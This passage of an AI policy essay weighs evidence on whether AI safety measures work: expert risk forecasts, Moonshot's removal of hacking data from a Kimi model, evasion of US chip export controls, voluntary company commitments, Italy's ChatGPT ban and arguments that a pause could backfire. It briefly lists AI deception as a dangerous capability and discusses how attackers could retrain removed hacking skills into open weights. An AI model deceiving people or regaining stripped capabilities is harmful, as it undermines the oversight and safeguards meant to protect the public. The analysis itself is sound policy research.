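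The same people estimated the chance that humans would, by accident or on purpose, cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%, and the estimates moved much closer together. Participants had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial's results may not explain all of the change.

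Parry and colleagues then asked how large the risk would be if a trial had a more alarming result, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast was 0.7%. So a fivefold gain in laboratory success would only slightly more than double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. On these figures, even perfect model safeguards would remove about 57% of the risk, compared with 80% if the risk rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, as Williams and colleagues found.

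### Forecasts for 24 kinds of risk

For dangers other than epidemics, the largest set of forecasts is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

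They did this under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make an effort to address the risks. The table shows the average probability of a catastrophe for four of the five most severe risks, and the proportion by which it falls in the second scenario.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share removed |
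|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics (unsafe racing) | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The last column does not give r for any particular measure. For the second scenario, the experts were told only that organisations and governments "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they worried that details, such as a share of GDP, would anchor people on numbers whose meaning was unclear. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured voluntary tests and another a licensing law with inspectors, and their answers would have been averaged together.

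The word "cost-effective" also rules out failure, because an effort that did nothing to reduce the risk couldn't be cost-effective. Experts could still say how much they expected good policies to achieve, but a sceptic who thought that none of the available policies would work had no natural way to say so.

Saeri and colleagues also can't tell why some risks fell more than others. The risk from dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 percentage points, and smaller risks generally fell by less. Experts may think that the larger risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them is already under way. But the differences could also arise if everyone cut each risk by the same proportion. With a cut of two fifths, a risk of 20% would fall by 8 points and one of 10% by 4, even though neither was easier to reduce. Three of the four shares in the table are close to two fifths, which fits this explanation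 quite well.

Competitive dynamics is the exception, at 58%. This is surprising, since many people regard getting rivals to cooperate as the hardest part of AI policy. A likely reason is that the experts had to imagine organisations and governments making an effort, which already assumes the cooperation that is hard to get. Companies race partly because they don't expect others to be careful. The difference may also be partly noise. The 95% interval for the 16.6% is 12.0% to 21.6%, and only 68 of the 272 experts listed competitive dynamics as a field they knew.

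Even a reliable estimate of the share of risk removed wouldn't show what the mitigations are worth, because the study counts very different losses as a catastrophe: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. If the loss is $100 billion, cutting its probability by 9.5 percentage points is worth $9.5 billion. If the loss is a million lives, valued at the $10 million per life that US agencies use, the same cut is worth $950 billion. An expert on cyberattacks might well have been thinking of the financial loss, and an expert on biological weapons might well have been thinking of the deaths.

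The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has newer forecasts that depend on the speed of AI progress, not on any policy. The median expert gave a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. A law that slowed progress might have an r below the 80% these figures suggest. In the slow scenario, the technology might simply turn out to be difficult, in which case nobody could build the most dangerous systems. If a law held progress back, people might still be able to build them in secret or after the law lapsed.

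### Agreement that a measure would help

An older survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), presented 76 experts with 27 measures that developers could take. The experts rated how far they agreed that each would effectively reduce four kinds of large-scale harm: disruption of critical sectors such as power or communications, damage to democracy, discrimination, and threats to public safety such as biological weapons. They did not estimate how large the reductions would be.

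Agreement was highest for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, at 70–91% depending on the harm. It was 70–86% for risk assessments before a model's release and 62–87% for independent audits before release. At least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible.

High agreement that a measure is effective doesn't imply that its effect is large. If every expert believed that incident reports would remove 2% of a risk and considered that effective, agreement would be 100%, but the average estimated reduction would be only 2%. If half of them believed that a strict limit on capabilities would remove 80% of the risk and the other half believed it would do nothing, agreement would be only 50%, but the average estimated reduction would be 40%. Ranking these measures by agreement would put incident reports first, although their expected effect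 is a twentieth as large.

Uuk and colleagues also told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that a capable regulator was overseeing it. This excluded non-compliance, but also much of what people dispute about tractability. For example, an audit might fail because the auditors lack the skill to find a hidden fault or depend on the company for work, and the assumptions rule out both problems. Several participants objected that the measures' effectiveness depended on big "ifs" of this kind. Uuk and colleagues accept that the results may therefore be too optimistic.

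The sample may have biased the results in the same direction. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited completed the survey, and AI safety researchers made up more than a third of those who did. People from industry, who might know most about what goes wrong in practice, were 17% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. The survey also didn't ask about costs, so an expert who agreed that a measure would work could still oppose it.

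Later work has not yet both listed particular measures and estimated how much each would reduce the risk. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a catalogue that Saeri helped to write, sorts proposed measures into types but doesn't assess their effectiveness, their cost or how they affect one another. These interactions matter because measures often overlap. If an audit and an incident report would each catch the same 30% of dangerous faults, adopting both would still catch only 30%. In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues recommended a Delphi study of mitigations as a next step.

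### What a lower test score shows

Some safeguards have an immediate effect that a developer can measure. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download, run and modify. Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and from the simulated environments in which it learns by trial and error. In the company's test of how well it could find and exploit software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these precautions, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

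This comparison has an advantage over all the forecasts above because it shows results with and without the safeguard. Unless something else differed between the two versions, leaving the material out made the model worse at this test. Moonshot ran the test itself and had a reason to choose one that made its safeguard look good, but a 9.5-point fall is modest enough to be believable.

The score fell by about a tenth, while the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Either change could be closer to the reduction in harm from the model, depending on what an attacker needs. The table assumes that each attempt in a real attack is independent of the others and as likely to succeed as in the test.

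| What the attack requires | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success in one attempt | 90.5% | 81% | 10% |
| Five successes in a row | 61% | 35% | 43% |
| At least one success in two attempts | 99.1% | 96.4% | 3% |

The same safeguard could therefore prevent almost half of many-step attacks if one mistake exposes the attacker, but hardly any attacks in which the attacker can try again. Neither assumption behind the table is realistic. Real targets have defenders who respond, and a flaw that defeats the model once may defeat it every time, but the test score doesn't account for either fact.

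The result also depends on the baseline. According to InternetUA, Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is better at cyberattacks than its predecessor even with the safeguard, so people who downloaded it still got a better hacking tool. The right baseline is 90.5% when deciding whether to remove the training material, and what attackers could already obtain when deciding whether to release the weights at all. The rule that Williams and colleagues asked about, which requires developers to keep weights private, would have prevented the release.

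Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would raise the overall limit of cyber capabilities. By that standard, the safeguard's value depends on what models other companies have released. If attackers could already download a model that scored 90%, they would use it and the safeguard would prevent nothing, but removing the material may have mattered a good deal if Kimi was the best hacking model available to download.

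Because the weights are public, attackers can also try to train the missing skills back in. Some experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues had the same worry about "unlearning", which removes a dangerous ability from a model after training. Leaving the material out of the training data may be harder to reverse, since the model never learned it, but a score of 81% at release doesn't show how hard. A more informative test would be to give a skilled team the weights, a set of hacking data and a fixed budget, and see how close to 90.5% they could get. If they came close in a weekend for a few thousand dollars, the safeguard would stop only attackers who lacked that money or skill.

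Finally, a lower score also hurts defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models can improve security because more organisations can use them to check their own software. A model that finds fewer flaws is less useful for this too, so overall harm falls by less than successful attacks by the model's users do.

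## Would the measures be obeyed?

Moonshot chose to make Kimi worse at hacking. A government that wanted every developer to do the same would have to enforce a rule, and compliance (k) would depend on four things. The rule has to be precise enough to make clear what counts as a breach. Someone has to be able to detect a breach. An authority needs the power and staff to act on it. And the penalty, after allowing for the chance of never getting caught, has to be larger than the gain from cheating.

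The best evidence on all four comes from American limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China. The limits took effect in October 2022, and evading them is very profitable.

### Four ways to fail

The first version of the limits let Nvidia legally sell China two powerful chips, the A800 and the H800, so enforcement could not have stopped those sales. Officials knew this by December 2022, according to Gregory Allen's testimony to Congress, but the government didn't restrict these chips until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly that year exceeded $9 billion, though the share from these two chips is unknown.

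A breach can also go undetected. Smugglers work through shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Even a large and well-known buyer can be hard to check. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them when it audited the company in late 2025, according to Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all the rest in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. The US Department of Justice is now leading a criminal investigation, according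 to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

The authority may be too weak to act on the violations it finds. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces the export controls, saw its enforcement budget shrink in real terms while its duties grew. CNAS estimates that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than double that annual budget. The bureau has no power over the dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal.

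Finally, cheating may be profitable even for people who sometimes get caught. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists a deal in which servers worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million, a gain of about $53 million before expenses. If a smuggler has a 25% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed 53/0.25 = $212 million to make such a deal unprofitable on average. If the chance is 10%, it must exceed $530 million. CNAS thinks that several documented cases could each have led to penalties of over $200 million, which is about enough if the chance is 25%. But it also finds that smuggling American technology to China has rarely led to any penalty. And a shell company with no assets can't pay such a large fine.

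### How many chips got through?

CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the chips smuggled through the end of 2025 have the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of all the AI computing power in China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely volume each one sold, which gave about 700,000 after an adjustment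 for sales that bypass dealers. The final estimate combines the two results.

The weakest number is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, borrowed partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range from 10% to 80%. The first estimate varies eightfold across that range. Counting dealers narrows the uncertainty, but less than a fully independent estimate would, because reporters may have seen the same chips leaving a warehouse in Singapore and arriving at a shop in Shenzhen. Epoch AI also took much of its model of dealers from CNAS, so the rough agreement between the two organisations is weaker evidence than it appears. Customs records offer a more independent clue. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports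 to China.

The effect of the controls depends on how many chips China would have had without them. The fact that a third of China's computing power was smuggled therefore doesn't show that the controls were two-thirds effective. On Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents in all, including smuggled chips. Nobody knows whether it would otherwise have had closer to 5 million or 2.5 million. The controls kept out 62% of the chips if the number was 5 million, but only 24% if it was 2.5 million.

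### Renting chips abroad

These estimates leave out chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet. Grunewald explains that this remote use was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Together, smuggled and rented chips probably provided almost half of China's AI computing power.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused Moonshot of using both routes. He said the company had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which Chinese companies may not buy, and had used others in Thailand. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) states the accusation as fact in its headline, but reports only Kratsios's claim, to which Moonshot did not respond.

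A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes part of the gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. Data centres linked to work as a single system count as one. Those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter files monthly reports.

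A numerical threshold makes clear what counts as a violation, but a developer could stay below it by renting 700 chips at each of several unconnected data centres. That would be a poor way to train one huge model, though it might be good enough for smaller experiments or for running a finished model. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The chips used for these systems can often train a language model too, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing as well as who was paying for them.

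American inspectors can't freely enter a data centre in Johor, so the US government is relying on pressure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter chip licensing. That may work on Malaysia, which wants American chips and customers. The 90 days run until mid-February 2027, so there is no evidence yet about how many data centres will comply.

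### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

Chinese developers have depended heavily on American chips. CNAS found that only two of the 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that there were too few Huawei chips to train frontier models, and that they were spread across many developers and often defective. The head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek has called the controls the biggest barrier to progress, according to the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for stricter enforcement.

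The most specific evidence is a more recent forecast. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast assumes a complete loss of access, but the new rule allows for licences and exempts small amounts of computing power. Moonshot may also have reasons to exaggerate the damage, for instance to persuade data centres abroad to lobby against the rule.

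Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has fallen behind its plan to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026. But the delay began before the new rule could have had much effect, and one of the sources blamed it partly on American companies' growing success in preventing distillation, the training of a model on a more capable model's answers. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three to four times its size. If that is true, counting chips overstates how much a shortage limits a developer.

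Even a clear slowdown in China wouldn't show that the controls reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their stated purpose is to protect American national security. Suppose the total risk is 10%, with 7 percentage points from American developers and 3 from Chinese developers, and that slower progress in China removes 1 point. The total falls to 9%, so e is 0.1. If American companies also use their longer lead to test their models more carefully, and this removes 2 more points, the total falls to 7% and e is 0.3. Most of the possible benefit in this example depends on what American companies do with the extra time, which the controls don't regulate. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the controls will spur China to make better chips.

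### Promises without penalties

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and looks for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

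On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple met 13.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. Companies did worst on protecting the weights of unreleased models, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, which can differ from compliance in either direction. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how gets zero, though it may have good reasons for secrecy. On the other hand, the average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, largely because half the companies made no models that produce them and so passed automatically. Among the eight that made such models, the average was 83.9%. The 53% therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate of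 k.

The study also can't show how much the promises changed what companies did. Every company published information about what its models could do, but a company with a product to sell would do that anyway. Measuring the effect of the promises would require comparing each company's behaviour after signing with its behaviour before, or with that of similar companies that didn't sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have changed.

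Some of the promises, such as one to "empower" teams working on trust and safety, were too vague to break. Two of the researchers scored every company independently, and even with a written rubric they initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgments. A regulator trying to prove a breach would have had the same trouble.

When a company writes its own rules, it can also keep the right to make exceptions. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined the April 2025 version of OpenAI's plan for handling dangerous capabilities. They classified its provisions by how strongly they bind the company, from allowing an action to demanding it. By their reading, the plan "requests" tests of whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement, but demands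 none. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members, can reject its advice and can decide without it, with oversight from a board committee. The plan also allows OpenAI to release more dangerous models if other developers have done so.

Part of this result comes from the method. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is only a PDF file, but so is any policy a company writes for itself, however strict its wording. They analysed what the plan allows OpenAI to do, not what OpenAI did. Their finding is compatible with the top score Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI, since a company can keep most of its promises while remaining free to stop.

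A law can make a developer's safety plan harder to abandon. Under a law like California's, a developer that skipped a test promised in its own plan could face a penalty. But if the plan let the chief executive overrule the safety group, doing so would still comply with the plan. The law would add little unless it also set a minimum standard for the plan.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A mandatory rule is also weak if the banned product remains available in neighbouring countries. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Because the ban was sudden and applied to only one country, researchers could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere.

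Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with about 6,400 users in Austria and France. They measured how the Italians' output changed after the ban and subtracted the change in the other two countries, to remove the effect of anything that affected all three equally. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from its usual 2.4%, or by roughly half, in the first two working days. Over the next three working days there was no clear difference.

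Italians also looked for ways round the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make users appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher on a 100-point scale than expected without the ban. Over the week, the average increase was about 21 points. The number of people using Tor bridges, which disguise internet traffic and are hard to block, rose by about 9%.

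Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that people quickly got round the ban and then worked as before. That is plausible, but searching for a VPN isn't the same as using one, and the search data cover all Italian internet users, not just the programmers in the study. Releases are also rare, and broader measures of the same programmers' activity showed no significant change. Another study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week. A smaller but longer fall would be consistent with some people continuing to obey the ban.

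Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), gives a reason why some might have obeyed the ban: many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their computers. The ban may therefore have hurt employers with such rules more than people working at home. That fits the first result, which appeared only among users affiliated with an organisation, though those users may simply have relied on ChatGPT more for work.

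The ban is a better guide to rules about using AI than to rules about building it. A VPN takes minutes to set up and gives access to a model running legally in another country, but training a frontier model in secret requires thousands of expensive chips and somewhere to run them for months.

### Checking an agreement between countries

Most proposals to verify an international agreement rely on that difference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification for large-scale AI, which it defines as computing that would take thousands of high-end chips several months. It excludes most smaller projects because checking them would require more precise methods and more intrusion, perhaps into people's home computers. Two of the layers might also work for small-scale use of frontier models.

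*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how inspectors could confirm that chips they know about aren't being used for a large training run. It focuses on pretraining and accepts that limiting the size of training runs is an "imprecise" way to reduce risk. A large run may be safe, and a dangerous capability may come from later training or from giving a finished model more computing power when it is used. But such limits could slow a race between countries while AI is improving very quickly, when governments might most need the time.

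Both approaches work best for chips whose location is known. Epoch AI's median estimate is that enough computing power has been smuggled for more than 100 secret clusters of 5,000 H100s each. Inspectors could check every declared data centre in China and still miss them. CNAS recommends software that lets owners prove where their chips are, and CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certified distributors, approved shippers and digital records for each delivery. These steps would mainly help track chips that companies haven't sold yet.

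Improving algorithms are another problem. If Z.AI's claim about GLM-5.4 is right, developers can sometimes match a large model with a much smaller one, so a limit that covers every dangerous training run today may miss some in two years. Negotiators could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection.

Verification also can only detect a breach, not punish it. The United States can threaten to cut off Malaysia's supply of chips, but neither it nor China can easily punish the other, and no court has authority over both. If inspectors found a secret training run, the most likely penalty would be the other side's withdrawal from compliance. That might deter a government that wanted the agreement to last, but not one that expected to win the race before anyone could respond.

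### Does partial enforcement buy time?

Supporters of imperfect controls can argue that smuggling is slow, expensive and hard to do on a large scale. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 chips and buys them in 42 batches of up to 2,400, the size of one order in the CNAS report. If each batch has an independent 25% chance of detection, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is less than one in 100,000. A developer that needs only one batch has a 75% chance of avoiding detection. Enforcement that catches only a minority of batches could therefore still prevent a secret project of frontier size.

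Chip smuggling is often detected too late to stop it. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a single intermediary. Epoch AI estimates that these servers contained about 80,000 chips. Prosecutors believe at least half of the chips had reached China before the scheme was discovered.

The opposing view is that weak enforcement mostly punishes those who obey. A data-centre operator that turns away Chinese customers loses their business to one that accepts them, and a Chinese developer that uses only legal chips falls behind one that doesn't. Over time this could shift the work towards those least willing to follow rules, including safety rules.

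Which view is right depends partly on how large a project has to be before it is dangerous. If only the largest training runs could cause a catastrophe, a rule that small projects often evade can still remove most of the danger. If a few hundred chips are enough, the same rule burdens everyone who complies and leaves much of the danger in place. The answer also depends on who is in the lead. A rule that slows nine out of ten developers by a year delays dangerous AI by a year if the tenth is far behind, but doesn't delay it if the tenth was going to build it first.

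## Could a measure make things worse?

A rule that slows every developer except the most reckless one may put that developer in the lead, which would make a catastrophe more likely. This is backfire, and people often confuse it with two less serious faults, failure and side costs. A measure fails if it leaves the risk unchanged, like an audit that finds nothing and changes nobody's plans. Side costs are losses of some other kind. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* gives the example of US states that require hundreds of hours of training from anyone who wants to braid hair for money. The requirement keeps people out of the trade to prevent a few infections, but nobody thinks it causes infections. In the decision rule, side costs raise C, failure makes e zero, and only backfire can make e negative. If e is negative, no estimate of the risk can justify the measure.

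In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener argued that governments tend to look at one danger at a time and miss the dangers that their remedies create. They called the danger a measure is meant to reduce the "target risk" and any danger it adds a "countervailing risk". Airbags, for example, save adults in car crashes but have killed some children and small adults. Both harms are deaths, so one can subtract the deaths airbags cause from the lives they save.

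Other countervailing risks are harder to compare with the risks a measure is meant to reduce. *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* mentions schemes for global government, which could reduce many risks through cooperation but make repressive totalitarianism more likely. Weighing these effects requires a view of how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. The risk of tyranny belongs in the cost C unless the definition of catastrophe includes tyranny, in which case it belongs in the backfire term b.

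### How a measure could raise the risk

The most familiar worry is that AI work will move to less careful developers. Suppose a licensing law makes 60% of AI work 30% safer, which removes 18% of the total risk, and the other 40% moves abroad. If moving makes that work m times as dangerous, it adds 0.4 × (m − 1) of the original total risk. The law increases the total risk only if m is above 1.45, so the new country has to be much laxer than the old one.

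Work can also shift to other companies without anyone relocating. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies can monitor their models closely, or delay when something looks risky, only if they have a lead, so if the leading companies paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) His argument holds only if the leaders are more careful than their followers and use their lead for safety.

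A weak rule can create false assurance. Suppose an audit removes 20% of the danger from each model, but hospitals and banks trust the certificate and so use AI more widely. If use grows by 25%, the benefit is gone, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and any further growth makes the total danger greater than it was before the audit. This happens only if buyers trust the certificate more than it deserves. If they ignore it, the audit may waste money but can't backfire in this way.

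Early rules can also entrench practices that don't work. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), the blogger prof serious, a chartered engineer, worries that rules about speculative harms will protect established companies and obstruct the experiments needed to understand the risk. The American chip controls may already be outdated, because they assume that larger training runs are the key to greater capabilities, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) questions whether such runs are still the main chokepoint. But an outdated rule is usually just useless. It makes things worse only if it displaces something better, for example if regulators spend so much time measuring training runs that they have none left for testing finished models.

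Restrictions on AI capabilities may weaken defenders as well as attackers. According to Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), the capabilities that create risk are also the tools for managing it, and security will depend on making them widely available. Limiting models' hacking skills therefore makes security worse if attackers get those skills elsewhere while defenders comply with the limit, but it helps if it delays attackers long enough for defenders to fix their systems.

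Finally, a government could use safety powers to take control of AI, for instance by refusing a licence to a company that won't help with surveillance. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, the policy analyst Dean Ball discusses a clash between Anthropic and the US Department of War over restrictions on how AI may be used. That clash happened without a licensing law, but such a law would have given the government another way to pressure the company. The danger is greatest where no court or legislature can stop the abuse.

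### Belrose's argument against a pause

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that pausing AI development would make a catastrophe more likely. She was responding to an open letter that called for a pause. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most advanced model at the time, and some of her premises have held up better over time than others.

Belrose first argues that advocates of a pause should have to show that its benefits significantly outweigh its drawbacks, because governments don't pause most new technologies. One reader of her essay replied that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, so they are a poor comparison for one that might. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that a pause would help.

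Belrose's next premise is that alignment research depends on feedback. Researchers need to see how models misbehave, try a correction and check the result. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4. As evidence, she points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no model that resembled a general intelligence. She thinks their theories achieved very little and may have misled people.

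Dario Amodei now says much the same about 2023, but he draws the opposite conclusion for 2026, because today's models are capable enough that researchers can learn from how they fail. Belrose could reply that next year's models would teach researchers even more, but that argument would apply at every stage, including when the next model is too dangerous to build.

She also thinks that almost all the danger of misalignment comes from sudden jumps, which leave no time to correct mistakes. She expects progress to be gradual by default, mainly because each further improvement in a model takes a much larger increase in computing power. Decker still used this argument in November 2026. However, if Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement, a jump could come even without a pause, and limiting that process might make progress smoother.

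The premise about hardware has received the most detailed replies. Belrose expected a pause to stop large training runs but not research on chips. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one, and developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. People call this accumulated potential an overhang. After a one-year pause, a dollar would buy only 32% more computing power, and after a three-year pause, 2.3 times as much.

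A commenter under *Against argument from overhang risk* calculated a far larger jump, 32,000-fold after three years. The commenter assumed that three new generations of graphics cards, each four times as good as the last, would make chips 64 times as good. Algorithms would improve by at least as much, and spending would double every year, for a total of 64 × 64 × 8. If chips and algorithms both improved at Belrose's rate instead, the total would be 2.3 × 2.3 × 8, or about 42, though algorithms may well improve faster than that. Much of this growth would have happened even without a pause, so only the part that arrives suddenly counts as backfire.

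The post itself argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips, investment in research and the number of people entering the field. Developers also couldn't catch up quickly afterwards, because many of the steps they missed would have to be done in sequence. Critics replied that video games and existing AI models would keep demand for chips high. The overhang would therefore be worse under a pause that covers only the largest training runs, which is probably the kind governments would adopt.

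AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says a jump would occur only if the limit either ended suddenly or was evaded, and progress could then return to where it would have been without the limit. If progress instead resumed at its old rate, a two-year pause would delay later advances by two years without causing a jump. Progress would probably catch up only partly, because developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one. AI Impacts therefore prefers safety tests on training runs, or a limit that rises gradually, to a limit that disappears on a fixed date.

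There is little historical evidence either way. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* at first found none. Readers then suggested navies between the world wars, when treaties limited the number of large warships. Total tonnage seems to show an overhang for the US navy and perhaps the Italian navy, but not for the navies of the other great powers.

Chips have kept improving, and Del Sozzo (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describes the growth in their performance as impressive. But an overhang also requires the chips to be available. The web spread so fast because many homes and offices already had computers and modems, Steve Newman explains in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026). Computing power for AI, by contrast, is now scarce, as his title suggests. A company that resumed training after a short pause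 might therefore have to take chips away from its paying customers.

### What if only some developers stop?

The premise about other countries has held up best. Belrose thought that a global pause was very unlikely because each country could gain so much by refusing to join. She expected that under a national pause, illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad, the least cautious researchers would work for foreign companies, and other governments would try to get ahead. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a reader described a national pause as a stop-gap until there were stronger international rules. Belrose answered that nobody could assume a national pause would lead to those rules, and asked whether it would be worse than no pause if it didn't.

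A similar argument broke out in the autumn of 2026 over what the blogger Scott Alexander calls SURA, or "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that companies, employees and countries that fear AI should stop building it whatever others do. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alexander's case against it. Alexander considers a global pause the best plan but thinks it will probably fail. Humanity's chances would then depend on safety-minded companies being in the lead, and SURA would remove those companies. Mowshowitz accepts this argument if everyone who worries about AI stops. But he thinks a few more people stopping could help or hurt, and he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even without a global pause.

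In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a unilateral pause that is less likely to backfire. One company stops its frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if the pause doesn't cause others to follow. The most it can lose is the lead it gives up while it waits. Deciding when to resume is difficult, and Irving points out that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do.

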